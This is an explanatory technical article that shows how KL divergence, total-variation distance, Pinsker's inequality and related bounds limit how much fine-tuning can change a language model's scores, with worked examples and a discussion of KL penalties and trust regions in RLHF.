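# Bounding how much fine-tuning changes a model's outputs with total-variation distance, Pinsker's inequality and KL penalties

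## Fine-tuning, output distributions and two ways to measure change

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a purpose such as following instructions or drafting legal text. It changes the weights that the model uses for every subject, so fine-tuning for legal work can also alter how well the model does arithmetic. Researchers measure such changes by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers before and after training. Most of the theory uses two measures of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total-variation distance (TV). Developers also monitor the KL divergence during training, and many add a penalty that keeps it low.

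### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To generate an answer, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

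π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats a language model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. The *base model*, π₀, is the model before the fine-tuning in question. It may come straight from pretraining on general text, or it may already have had some instruction training. The *fine-tuned model*, π, is the model after that fine-tuning.

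A model can give a very large number of answers. In one task from Ziegler and colleagues, the model continued a passage by 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10¹¹³ continuations. If each token in a continuation had a probability of one half, that continuation would come up about once in 17 million draws. Single tokens usually have a probability above zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, but the probability of a full sequence can be extremely small. Fine-tuning thus moves probability from some answers to others and seldom makes an answer strictly possible or impossible. It can shift probability for any prompt, including prompts not used in training.

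### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts with ready-made answers, which people or another model have written. Training makes these answers more probable. In symbols, it minimises

−E[ln π(y | x)], with y taken from the supplied answers,

where E stands for an average over the training data. The base model's probabilities do not appear in this formula. If the supplied answers are ones that the base model would almost never have produced, training pulls the model towards them all the same.

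In reinforcement learning (RL) the model generates its own answers and a reward function scores them. The reward may come from an automatic check against a known solution, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the quantity to minimise as

−E[A(x, y) ln π(y | x)], with y drawn from π itself.

Here A is the advantage, the reward of an answer relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Since the answers come from the current model, each step mostly reweights what the model was already fairly likely to produce, but many small steps can add up to a large change.

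### Side effects and forgetting

*Forgetting* is a fall in performance on tasks that the fine-tuning did not target. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and then checking for a drop in its scores on six unrelated benchmarks. These included MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

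The side effects of fine-tuning vary by model as well as by skill. In the legal-domain fine-tunes of *CapTrack* (2026), math performance fell in the Llama and Gemma model families but held steady in Qwen. On multilingual tasks, the losses were mainly in Llama and Qwen, and Gemma was largely unaffected.

Average accuracy can miss some of this change. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) counts changes on individual questions. A question that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards counts as forgetting, and the reverse counts as backward transfer. If 80 questions flip from right to wrong and 80 others from wrong to right, average accuracy stays the same, but Harmon's method counts 80 cases of forgetting. When a model samples its answers at random, the count can also include flips that training didn't cause, because a model that solves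 a question half the time will sometimes pass it on one run and fail it on the next. Harmon removes some of this noise by correcting for random guessing on multiple-choice tests.

### Total-variation distance and KL divergence

Take a single prompt, so that each model gives one distribution over answers. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. An event is any set of answers, for instance all the correct ones. Nobel (2023), in *Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Liebler Divergence*, gives the definition along with an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

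TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over all answers y. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change its value.

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken over samples from the first:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

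KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 only when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It is not symmetric. *Forward KL*, KL(π₀‖π), is an average over the base model's answers, and *reverse KL*, KL(π‖π₀), is an average over the fine-tuned model's answers.

**Example.** Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Fine-tuning moves a tenth of the probability from A to C.

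| Answer | Base model π₀ | Fine-tuned model π | Absolute difference | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1094 | −0.0912 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.047 |

TV is half of 0.2, or 0.1. Forward KL is 0.040 nats and reverse KL is 0.047 nats. KL is never negative, although individual terms in its sum can be.

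If A is the correct answer, accuracy on this prompt falls by ten percentage points, the largest drop a TV of 0.1 allows. If B is correct, accuracy doesn't change. TV therefore limits how far accuracy can fall but doesn't show whether it fell. TV also measures how well the two models can be told apart from a single answer. If either model is equally likely to have produced the answer, someone who sees it can identify the right model at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

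Now suppose the fine-tuned model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0. TV is again 0.1 and reverse KL is 0.108 nats, but forward KL is infinite, because the base model sometimes answers C and the fine-tuned model never does. A probability of exactly zero is rare in language models. If C instead has a probability of one in a million, and A's probability is reduced by the same amount, forward KL is about 1.06 nats while TV is still almost exactly 0.1. A small TV therefore does not imply a small KL divergence, although the converse is true by a result called Pinsker's inequality.

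Forward KL grows when the fine-tuned model nearly stops producing answers that the base model often gave, while reverse KL grows when the fine-tuned model often produces answers to which the base model assigned low probability.

The terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" also have a second use in the literature. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) associates SFT with forward KL and RL with reverse KL, but it compares the model with the optimal policy that training aims at, not with the base model. The reverse KL that RL "minimises" in this sense does not measure how far the fine-tuned model is from the base model.

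### Per token or per answer, and on which prompts

The KL divergence between two language models can be measured over one token or over a whole answer. The probability of an answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum, and the KL divergence over answers equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences. For reverse KL, this expectation is over answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes this decomposition as the common way to estimate reverse KL in RL training.

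The KL divergence over a whole answer can be much larger than the divergence per token. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 8 nats over 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. Over a 1,000-token answer, the same 8 nats would be 0.008 nats per token. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats can therefore mean that the model barely changed, if it is measured over whole answers, or that it changed heavily, if it is measured per token over long answers.

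The choice of prompts matters as much, because the definitions above apply to one prompt, whereas published figures are usually averages over a set. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note this practice in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. They also note that the exact KL divergence between two neural language models can't in general be computed, because the sum runs over infinitely many strings, so the figures are estimates from samples. An average of 0.03 nats may mean 0.03 on every prompt, or 3 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest.

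An average over one set of prompts also doesn't determine how much the outputs change on another. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forward KL on prompts from the new task, and measured forgetting on benchmarks with other prompts. The definitions of forward KL and forgetting don't connect them, so it takes experiments to find out whether the first predicts the second. The KL divergence between a base model and a fine-tuned one depends on the direction, the unit of text and the prompts, so two papers that report the same value may have measured very different amounts of change.

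### The KL-penalised objective

RL for language models often includes a term that charges the model for moving away from where it started. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form. In the notation used here, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))]

where r is the reward, the first average is over the fine-tuned model's answers, and both run over the training prompts. The divergence is reverse KL over whole answers. The coefficient β is the price of one nat. Papers usually call π₀ the reference policy, and it is often a model that has already gone through SFT.

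In practice, each sampled answer receives the adjusted reward r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twice as probable as under the base model loses about 0.07 in reward, while one that has become less probable gains a little. Implementations commonly apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end of the answer.

The objective predates today's language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used it in *Sequence Tutor* to generate melodies and molecules. They first trained a recurrent network, an earlier kind of sequence model, on existing data, then used RL to improve its output, with rewards for obeying rules of music theory or for drug-like properties. A frozen copy of the original network supplied the probabilities for the KL term. Their stated aim was to keep what the network had learned from data, since the rewards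 captured only part of what makes a good melody. *Sequence Tutor* appeared as a conference paper in 2017, the year to which Lambert dates the objective in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, though he links it to dialogue agents.

Two years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chat models that learned from a fixed collection of conversations with people. In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues used it in RL from human feedback (RLHF) on the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. They then used RL to maximise the reward model's score minus the penalty.

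Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to preserve variety in the answers, to keep the model in the range where the reward model's scores are valid, and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. They did not list preserving skill at unrelated tasks as a reason. They also found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, so readers cannot tell from β alone how far a model moved. In some experiments, they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence.

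Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. It has become less common in training agents that use tools, and Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers left it out. But developers can measure the KL divergence after any fine-tune, whether or not they used a penalty. They usually want to know whether the model can still do what it did before. If the measured divergence is small, what can they conclude about the model's capabilities?

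## The proof that a small KL divergence limits the change in any bounded score

If the measured divergence is small, developers can conclude that no bounded score has changed much, on average, over the prompts they used for the measurement. A bounded score is a grade for an answer that always lies in a fixed range, such as 0 for wrong and 1 for right. For a score between 0 and 1, the result is

|average score of π − average score of π₀| ≤ √(KL / 2)

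where KL is the divergence over whole answers, averaged over the prompts. At 0.02 nats the right-hand side is 0.1, so accuracy can rise or fall by at most ten percentage points.

The proof shows that TV limits the change in a score and that KL limits TV, then extends the result from one prompt to many. The full argument is in an appendix to *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a paper about teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests without making them worse at mathematics and science.

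### From total-variation distance to a score

Take one prompt and a score s(y) that always lies between a and b. The change in the expected score is

E_π[s] − E_π₀[s] = Σ s(y) [π(y) − π₀(y)]

Let A be the set of answers whose probability rose or stayed the same. Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so the total increase in probability over A equals the total decrease over the other answers. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, and that sum is the increase plus the decrease, so the increase and the decrease each equal TV.

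The score therefore rises most if every answer in A has the top grade b and every other answer has the bottom grade a. The rise is then b·TV − a·TV. If the grades are the other way round, the score falls by the same amount. For any other grades the change lies in between, so

|E_π[s] − E_π₀[s]| ≤ (b − a) · TV(π, π₀)

Only the width of the score's range matters. If a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, the width is 9, so a TV of 0.1 allows the average grade to move by up to 0.9. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) wanted to reward correct answers and penalise long ones. A penalty of one point per token would have given their reward a range of 2,049 and made their guarantee useless, so they divided the length by its maximum, which reduced the range to 2.

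### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality connects TV to the KL divergence:

TV(π, π₀) ≤ √(KL(π‖π₀) / 2)

Lee and colleagues prove it by reducing the problem to two outcomes. Suppose that someone records only whether an answer belongs to A, the group that gained probability. Write p for the probability of A under the fine-tuned model and q for its probability under the base model. Then p − q is exactly TV. The KL divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions has its own symbol, a lower-case kl:

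kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The full divergence splits into this quantity and two others:

KL(π‖π₀) = kl(p, q) + p · KL(within A) + (1 − p) · KL(outside A)

"KL(within A)" compares how the two models divide probability among the answers in A, and "KL(outside A)" does the same for the remaining answers. Neither can be negative, so the full divergence is at least kl(p, q). This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, by which discarding detail about an outcome never increases the KL divergence.

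We still need to show that kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)². As a function of p with q fixed, kl has zero value and zero slope at p = q. Its second derivative is 1/[p(1 − p)], which is at least 4 because p(1 − p) is at most ¼. Integrating twice from q gives the bound. So KL(π‖π₀) ≥ 2·TV², which rearranges to Pinsker's inequality.

In the earlier example with three answers, fine-tuning moved 0.1 of the total probability from answer A to answer C. Answers B and C form the group that kept or gained probability, and their combined probability rose from 0.4 to 0.5. The two-outcome divergence kl(0.5, 0.4) is 0.020 nats. The change within the group, where C's share grew and B's shrank, adds another 0.027 nats, which brings the reverse KL to 0.047 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits TV to at most 0.154, while the actual value is 0.1. Much of the gap comes from the 0.027 nats that the proof discards.

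Because TV is symmetric, the inequality holds for forward KL as well. A developer who has measured both can use the smaller one.

### A factor of two that some papers lose

*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method meant to reduce forgetting, states the theorem with √(2·KL) on the right-hand side for scores between 0 and 1. This bound is correct but twice as large as necessary. At 0.02 nats it allows a change of 20 percentage points instead of 10. It also stops limiting the change at 0.5 nats, whereas Pinsker's inequality limits it up to 2 nats.

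The proof picks up the extra factor of 2 before it applies Pinsker's inequality. Khan and colleagues replace every score by its largest possible size, 1, which leaves the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, or 2·TV. This step ignores that gains and losses cancel. Subtracting ½ from every score first fixes the problem. The subtraction shifts both models' averages equally, so the difference between them stays the same, but the scores now lie between −½ and ½. The same step then gives half the sum, which is TV. Without the subtraction, the proof gives the right constant for scores between −1 and 1, whose range is 2.

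*Diffusion Meta-Prompting and Steering for Generalizable Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) has the same factor in a bound for a loss between 0 and L_max. Different conventions may add to the confusion. In *On f-Divergences* (2018), variation distance means the whole sum of absolute differences, or 2·TV, and the inequalities account for this. A reader who combines a formula from one convention with a definition from the other will be off by a factor of two.

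A different proof confirms the smaller constant. *DSO* (2025), a paper on steering models to reduce bias, includes a "capability preservation" theorem with the limit σ√(2·KL). Here σ is chosen so that the score's tails under the base model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any score between 0 and 1, σ can be set to ½, which gives ½√(2·KL) = √(KL/2). The theorem also covers scores without a fixed range if extreme values are rare enough.

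### Averaging over prompts

A benchmark has many prompts, and the KL divergence differs from one to the next. Apply the result for a single prompt to each of them and average. The change in the average score is at most the average of the changes on single prompts, so

|change in average score| ≤ average of √(KLₓ / 2) ≤ √(average of KLₓ / 2)

where KLₓ is the divergence on prompt x. The second inequality is *Jensen's inequality* for the square root. The square root curves downwards, so the average of the roots is never larger than the root of the average. The two are equal only if the divergence is the same on every prompt.

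The two expressions can give very different limits. If the KL divergence is 0.03 nats on every prompt, both allow a change of 12.2 points. If the same average comes from 3 nats on one prompt in a hundred, the root of the average is still 12.2 points, but the average of the roots is only 1.2 points. The average score can't actually change by more than 1 point in this case, because only one per cent of the prompts are affected.

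A concentrated change therefore harms the average less than an even one with the same mean divergence, although it may ruin the answers to the prompts it affects. If the divergence for each prompt is known, averaging the square roots of the divergences can give a tighter limit. With only the mean, the best limit Pinsker's inequality can give is 12.2 points.

### An exact limit for a known starting score

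Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit whether the base model scored 50% or 99%. The base score is usually known, and using it gives a tighter limit. The proof above already contains the tool, since kl(p, q) never exceeds the full KL divergence. Let the two outcomes be "right" and "wrong" instead of membership in A. Then

kl(new accuracy, base accuracy) ≤ KL(π‖π₀)

The same argument works for partial credit. If an answer scores 0.7, we can toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and record only the result. The overall probability of heads is the model's expected score, and recording the toss instead of the answer cannot increase the divergence. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses this kind of reduction to two outcomes to prove a range of inequalities, including a sharper form of Pinsker's.

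The limit also holds for averages over prompts. If we treat the prompt and answer together as one outcome, the KL divergence between the two models' combined distributions is the average of the divergences on single prompts, because both models receive the same prompts. The formula therefore applies directly to the average scores and the average KL.

A computer can find the new accuracy by trying values until kl reaches the measured divergence, since no formula gives it directly. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends this numerical solution because it is at least as tight as any simplified version, including Pinsker's inequality.

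Suppose a developer measures KL(π‖π₀) = 0.02 nats on a benchmark. If the base model scored 70%, the fine-tuned model scores at least 60.6%, close to the 60% bound from Pinsker's inequality. If the base model scored 99%, the fine-tuned model scores at least 96.4%, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of only 89%. By symmetry, a failure that occurred in 1% of the base model's answers can occur in at most 3.6% after fine-tuning.

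Pinsker's inequality is looser at high accuracy because it replaces p(1 − p) in the second derivative, 1/[p(1 − p)], with its largest value, ¼, which occurs at p = 50%. At 99%, p(1 − p) is only 0.0099, so the same change in accuracy requires far more divergence than at 50%. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) states a version that keeps this term and bounds the change by √(2v·KL), where v is the largest value of p(1 − p) between the old score and the new one. Setting v to ¼ gives Pinsker's inequality.

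A better inequality between KL and TV would not help when the starting score is 99%. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, looks for the smallest limit on TV that holds for every pair of distributions with a given KL divergence, and shows that checking two-outcome distributions is enough to find it. Reid and Williamson derived an explicit formula for the best possible relation, settling a question Igor Vajda had posed some 40 years earlier. At 0.02 nats, the best limit is 9.99 points, and Pinsker's inequality gives 10. Pinsker's limit is loose at 99% only because a limit based on TV alone has to hold for every starting score.

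### When the limit is reached

Fine-tuning can reach the two-outcome limit exactly. Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly 70% of the time, and fine-tuning multiplies the probability of every right answer by 0.866 and that of every wrong answer by 1.313. Accuracy falls to 60.6%, and the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact only if the accuracy is near 50% and the change is small. For example, a uniform shift from 50% to 40% gives a KL divergence of 0.0201 nats, and the minimum under Pinsker's inequality is 0.02.

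The limits describe the worst case, in which all of the divergence comes from making right answers less likely. Actual fine-tunes are rarely like this. They also change wording, length and format, which adds to the divergence without necessarily affecting the score. For example, a model that starts every answer with a new greeting can have a large KL divergence from the base model and the same accuracy.

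A developer who can compute both models' probabilities can replace part of this worst case with measurements. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, propose the following procedure:

1. Sample answers from the base model.
2. For each answer, divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the base model.
3. Sort the answers from the highest ratio to the lowest.
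4. For each position in the list, record the share of answers down to that point and the sum of their ratios divided by the sum for the whole list.

The resulting curve gives the highest possible new score for every base score. Applying the same curve with the score's scale reversed gives the lowest. Apart from sampling error, no tighter limit holds for arbitrary bounded scores, because the curve depends on the full distribution of probability ratios and not only on their average logarithm.

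These bounds can differ widely for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a program draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence from the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.40 nats for N = 10. Suppose that 1% of the original answers have some property, such as containing an insult. Pinsker's inequality limits the share after sampling to 85%, and the two-outcome limit lowers this to 45%. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that the share cannot exceed 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, for any reward.

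They also tried the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with answers of up to 512 tokens to harmful requests. When they moved the model to another software package without retraining, the bounds on its compliance rate stayed fairly narrow, within five percentage points of the original rate on the StrongREJECT benchmark. When they stored the weights at lower precision, the bounds became wide. In one of these cases the measured rate was close to the lower bound, so wide bounds can be a reason to test the model again and not just a sign of a weak method. The procedure's error guarantee worsens as the largest probability ratio grows, which makes it harder to use when training has changed a model heavily.

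### Large divergences

Pinsker's inequality is vacuous from 2 nats on, where it allows a change of 100 points or more. For the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in one experiment, it would limit the change in accuracy to 200 points. The *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality* always stays below 1:

TV(π, π₀) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, describes the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as arguably more useful than Pinsker's. Its bound is looser by a factor of √2 for small divergences, but becomes the tighter of the two above about 1.6 nats. The same threshold appears in the thesis *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024).

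The table compares the two inequalities with the two-outcome limit. All figures use reverse KL.

| KL (nats) | Largest change, Pinsker | Largest change, Bretagnolle–Huber | Lowest new accuracy from 70% | Lowest new accuracy from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 14 points | 60.6% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 31 points | 48.5% | 91.9% |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 63 points | 21.6% | 77.8% |
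| 1 | 71 points | 80 points | 4.1% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 100 points | 93 points | 0% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 158 points | 99.7 points | 0% | 0% |

The Bretagnolle–Huber limit stays below 1, but it is little help to someone worried about forgetting. At 2 nats it allows a change of 93 points, which excludes no fall for a model that scored 70%, because that model can lose at most 70 points. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit is tighter than Pinsker's only when it allows a change of more than 89 points. It can therefore improve the guarantee against a fall only for scores above 89%, and the two-outcome limit is much better for those scores. At 2 nats and a base score of 99%, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality guarantees at least 6% accuracy and the two-outcome limit guarantees at least 42%.

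The two-outcome formula also gives the smallest reverse KL at which a model could lose a skill completely. For a base accuracy of q, this is −ln(1 − q), or 0.69 nats for a base accuracy of 50%, 1.2 nats for 70% and 4.6 nats for 99%. These divergences are over whole answers, so a long answer can reach them with a very small change per token.

### Reading the inequality backwards

The same inequality turns a measured change in a score into a minimum for the divergence:

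KL ≥ 2 · (change in score)²

In one experiment by Khan and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning reduced a small Qwen model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 66.9% to 42.3%. A fall of 24.6 points implies an average KL divergence of at least 2 × 0.246², or 0.12 nats, on those questions. The two-outcome formula raises this minimum slightly, to 0.127 nats for reverse KL. The looser constant in Khan and colleagues' theorem would give a minimum of only 0.03 nats, because a factor of two in the score becomes a factor of four in the divergence.

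This can reveal that the divergence differs between sets of prompts. If a developer measured 0.03 nats on the training prompts and then saw such a fall on a benchmark, the divergence on the benchmark's prompts would have to be at least four times as large. The training figure would be correct for the training prompts but would not apply to the benchmark.

Accuracy measured on a finite number of sampled answers contains random error, so a careful calculation uses the smallest fall consistent with the data. The divergence may be large even if the score did not change, since fine-tuning may have changed parts of the answers that the score ignores.

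### What the guarantee covers

The proof doesn't depend on which answers are right, so its limit holds for every bounded score at once, including accuracy, the refusal rate, the share of answers in valid French and any test invented later. A developer who runs a thousand tests doesn't need to loosen the limit to account for how many there are.

A score may also depend on several answers to the same prompt. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. This probability changes at most K times as fast as the accuracy of a single answer, so the paper multiplies Pinsker's limit by K. For ten answers with a divergence of 0.02 nats each, the result is a limit of 100 percentage points. Treating the ten answers as a single outcome gives a tighter limit. The divergences of independent answers add up to 0.2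 nats, so Pinsker's inequality allows a change of at most about 32 percentage points.

The guarantee applies to the average score of answers sampled from the same distributions used to compute the KL divergence. It may not hold for greedy decoding, which many evaluations use and which always picks the most probable token. Suppose the base model gives two one-token answers the probabilities 0.501 and 0.499, and fine-tuning swaps them. The KL divergence is less than 0.00001 nats, but the greedy answer changes, and accuracy on this prompt can go from 100% to 0%.

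Above all, the guarantee is limited to the prompts in the measurement. The method of Lee and colleagues is a good illustration. They sample answers from a frozen copy of the model, remove those that a safety classifier rejects and train the model on the rest. On a harmless prompt, the TV between the original answers and the filtered ones is exactly the probability of rejection. The rest of the change comes from imperfect training, and Pinsker's inequality limits it. For any score between 0 and 1, this gives

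|change in average score| ≤ average rejection rate + √(average KL(filtered answers‖π) / 2)

For the smallest of their Qwen3 models, the classifier rejected 1.07% of the answers to harmless prompts, so the filter can account for only about one point of any change on such prompts. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it rejected 11%. Lee and colleagues point out that their analysis does not establish that training makes the second term small, or that the scores hold up on a different set of prompts. A developer who wants the guarantee for a mathematics benchmark has to measure the divergence on that benchmark's prompts, over complete answers, which can run to thousands of tokens.

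## How small changes per token add up over a long answer

Training software often reports the KL divergence per token, but the guarantee depends on the divergence over whole answers. The *chain rule* for KL divergence, which is the sum over tokens mentioned earlier, connects the two. Over thousands of tokens, a tiny divergence per token can add up to a total so large that the guarantee no longer limits how much the outputs can change.

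### The chain rule

Take one prompt x, and write cₜ for the prompt together with the first t − 1 tokens of an answer. The log-ratio for the answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

ln [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)] = Σₜ ln [π₀(yₜ | cₜ) / π(yₜ | cₜ)]

Now average both sides over the base model's answers. The left-hand side becomes the forward KL. On the right, first hold cₜ fixed and average over the next token. This gives D(cₜ), the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Then average over the contexts cₜ that the base model produces:

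KL(π₀‖π) = Σₜ E[D(cₜ)]

For reverse KL, the contexts come from the fine-tuned model's own answers. Summing per-token divergences measured on other texts, such as the answers in an SFT dataset, does not give the divergence over either model's answers.

The sum gives every position the same weight. A different first word may lead to a completely different answer, but it adds only the divergence at that word if the two models continue each beginning the same way.

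If the divergence is at most δ nats at each of T tokens, the total is at most Tδ, and Pinsker's inequality gives

TV(π, π₀) ≤ √(Tδ / 2)

The bound holds even if δ is only the average change per token, because it depends only on the sum of the changes. The table applies this to answers of 4,096 tokens. The last column uses the two-outcome limit and reverse KL.

| KL per token (nats) | KL per answer (nats) | Pinsker's limit on TV | Lowest new accuracy from 70% |
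|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0041 | 0.045 | 65.8% |
| 0.00001 | 0.041 | 0.14 | 56.4% |
| 0.0001 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 26.1% |
| 0.0005 | 2.05 | 1.01 | 0% |

For a 4,000-token answer, Pinsker's inequality allows accuracy to change by up to 45 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token. At 0.0005 nats per token, it no longer limits the change at all. To guarantee a change of at most ten points, a developer would need a divergence below 0.000005 nats per token.

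### The coupling bound

A second bound uses the TV at each token instead of the KL divergence. Let ε be the largest TV between the two models' next-token distributions in any context. Each model generates an answer using the same random numbers, arranged so that the models pick the same token as often as possible. This construction is called a *coupling*, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) explains it as running both policies from a shared random seed.

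As long as the two answers have been identical so far, they differ at the next token with probability at most ε. They therefore agree all the way through with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. An event can only be more probable under one model than under the other because of the runs in which the answers differ, so

TV(π, π₀) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the TV distance between two models' distributions over whole answers is at most the sum of the expected TV distances at each token. So here too, average per-token distances are enough to bound the distance over whole answers.

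When only the KL divergence per token is known, √(Tδ/2) is the better bound. Pinsker's inequality limits ε to √(δ/2), so the coupling bound can be as large as T√(δ/2), which is √T times √(Tδ/2). At 0.0001 nats per token and 4,096 tokens, the coupling bound can be as large as 29, while √(Tδ/2) is 0.45. If ε is known separately, the coupling bound is smaller for answers shorter than δ/(2ε²) tokens.

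For example, suppose the base model chooses between two tokens with equal probability at every position, and fine-tuning raises the first token's probability to 50.7%. The KL divergence is 0.0001 nats per token. Over 4,096 tokens, the TV is about 0.35, not far below Pinsker's limit of 0.45. The first token appears more than 2,062 times in 33% of the base model's answers and 67% of the fine-tuned model's.

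Suppose instead that fine-tuning raises the probability of a fatal error at each token from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The TV distance per token is 0.00001 and the reverse KL is 0.000082 nats. Over 4,096 tokens, the probability of avoiding a fatal error falls by 4.0 percentage points. The coupling bound limits this drop to 4.1 points, while Pinsker's inequality limits it to 41 points with reverse KL and 14 with forward KL.

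Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound than coupling when fine-tuning slightly shifts probability between common tokens, but a looser one when it makes an extremely rare token somewhat less rare.

### Trust regions limit each training step

RL algorithms also limit changes in the policy, but for a different purpose. Training alternates between generating a batch of answers and updating the model on them. Let πₖ be the policy that generates the batch and πₖ₊₁ the policy after the update. For each token in an answer, let ρₜ be its probability under πₖ₊₁ divided by its probability under πₖ. The exact change in the average reward is

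E[r · (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T − 1)], with answers from πₖ

A product of thousands of ratios varies enormously from one answer to the next, so a batch gives a poor estimate of this average. Algorithms replace the product with a sum, which gives the *surrogate objective*:

L = E[r · ((ρ₁ − 1) + (ρ₂ − 1) + … + (ρ_T − 1))]

The surrogate is accurate for very small updates but soon becomes inaccurate over long answers. If each of 4,096 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 60 times as probable. The exact factor is then 60 − 1 = 59, while the surrogate's factor is 4,096 × 0.001 ≈ 4.1.

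A *trust region* is a neighbourhood of πₖ in which the surrogate is accurate enough to follow. Sham Kakade and John Langford proved a bound on the error in 2002 for new policies that are mixtures of the old policy and another one. Schulman and colleagues extended it to arbitrary policies in Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Their theorem discounts later rewards. For language models, Qi and colleagues derive a version without discounting, in which the answer length takes over the role of the discount. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is

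|actual change in average reward − L| ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε²

where ε is now the largest TV between πₖ and πₖ₊₁ at any token. The square has a simple explanation in terms of coupling. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first token at which the two policies disagree, so an error requires at least two disagreements. There are T(T − 1)/2 pairs of positions, and the policies disagree at both with probability at most ε².

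If L is larger than the right-hand side, the update must raise the average reward. The theorem bounds the surrogate's error for one reward and one update. It does not limit the total change from the base model π₀, and it does not cover skills that the reward leaves out.

Schulman and colleagues found that a penalty as strong as their theory required would make the steps very small. In their experiments, they instead limited the average KL(πₖ‖πₖ₊₁) to 0.01 nats per action, as a heuristic substitute for limiting the maximum over all situations. They ran 200 updates on simulated robots and 500 on Atari games. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later gave a worst-case result for the average, using Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities.

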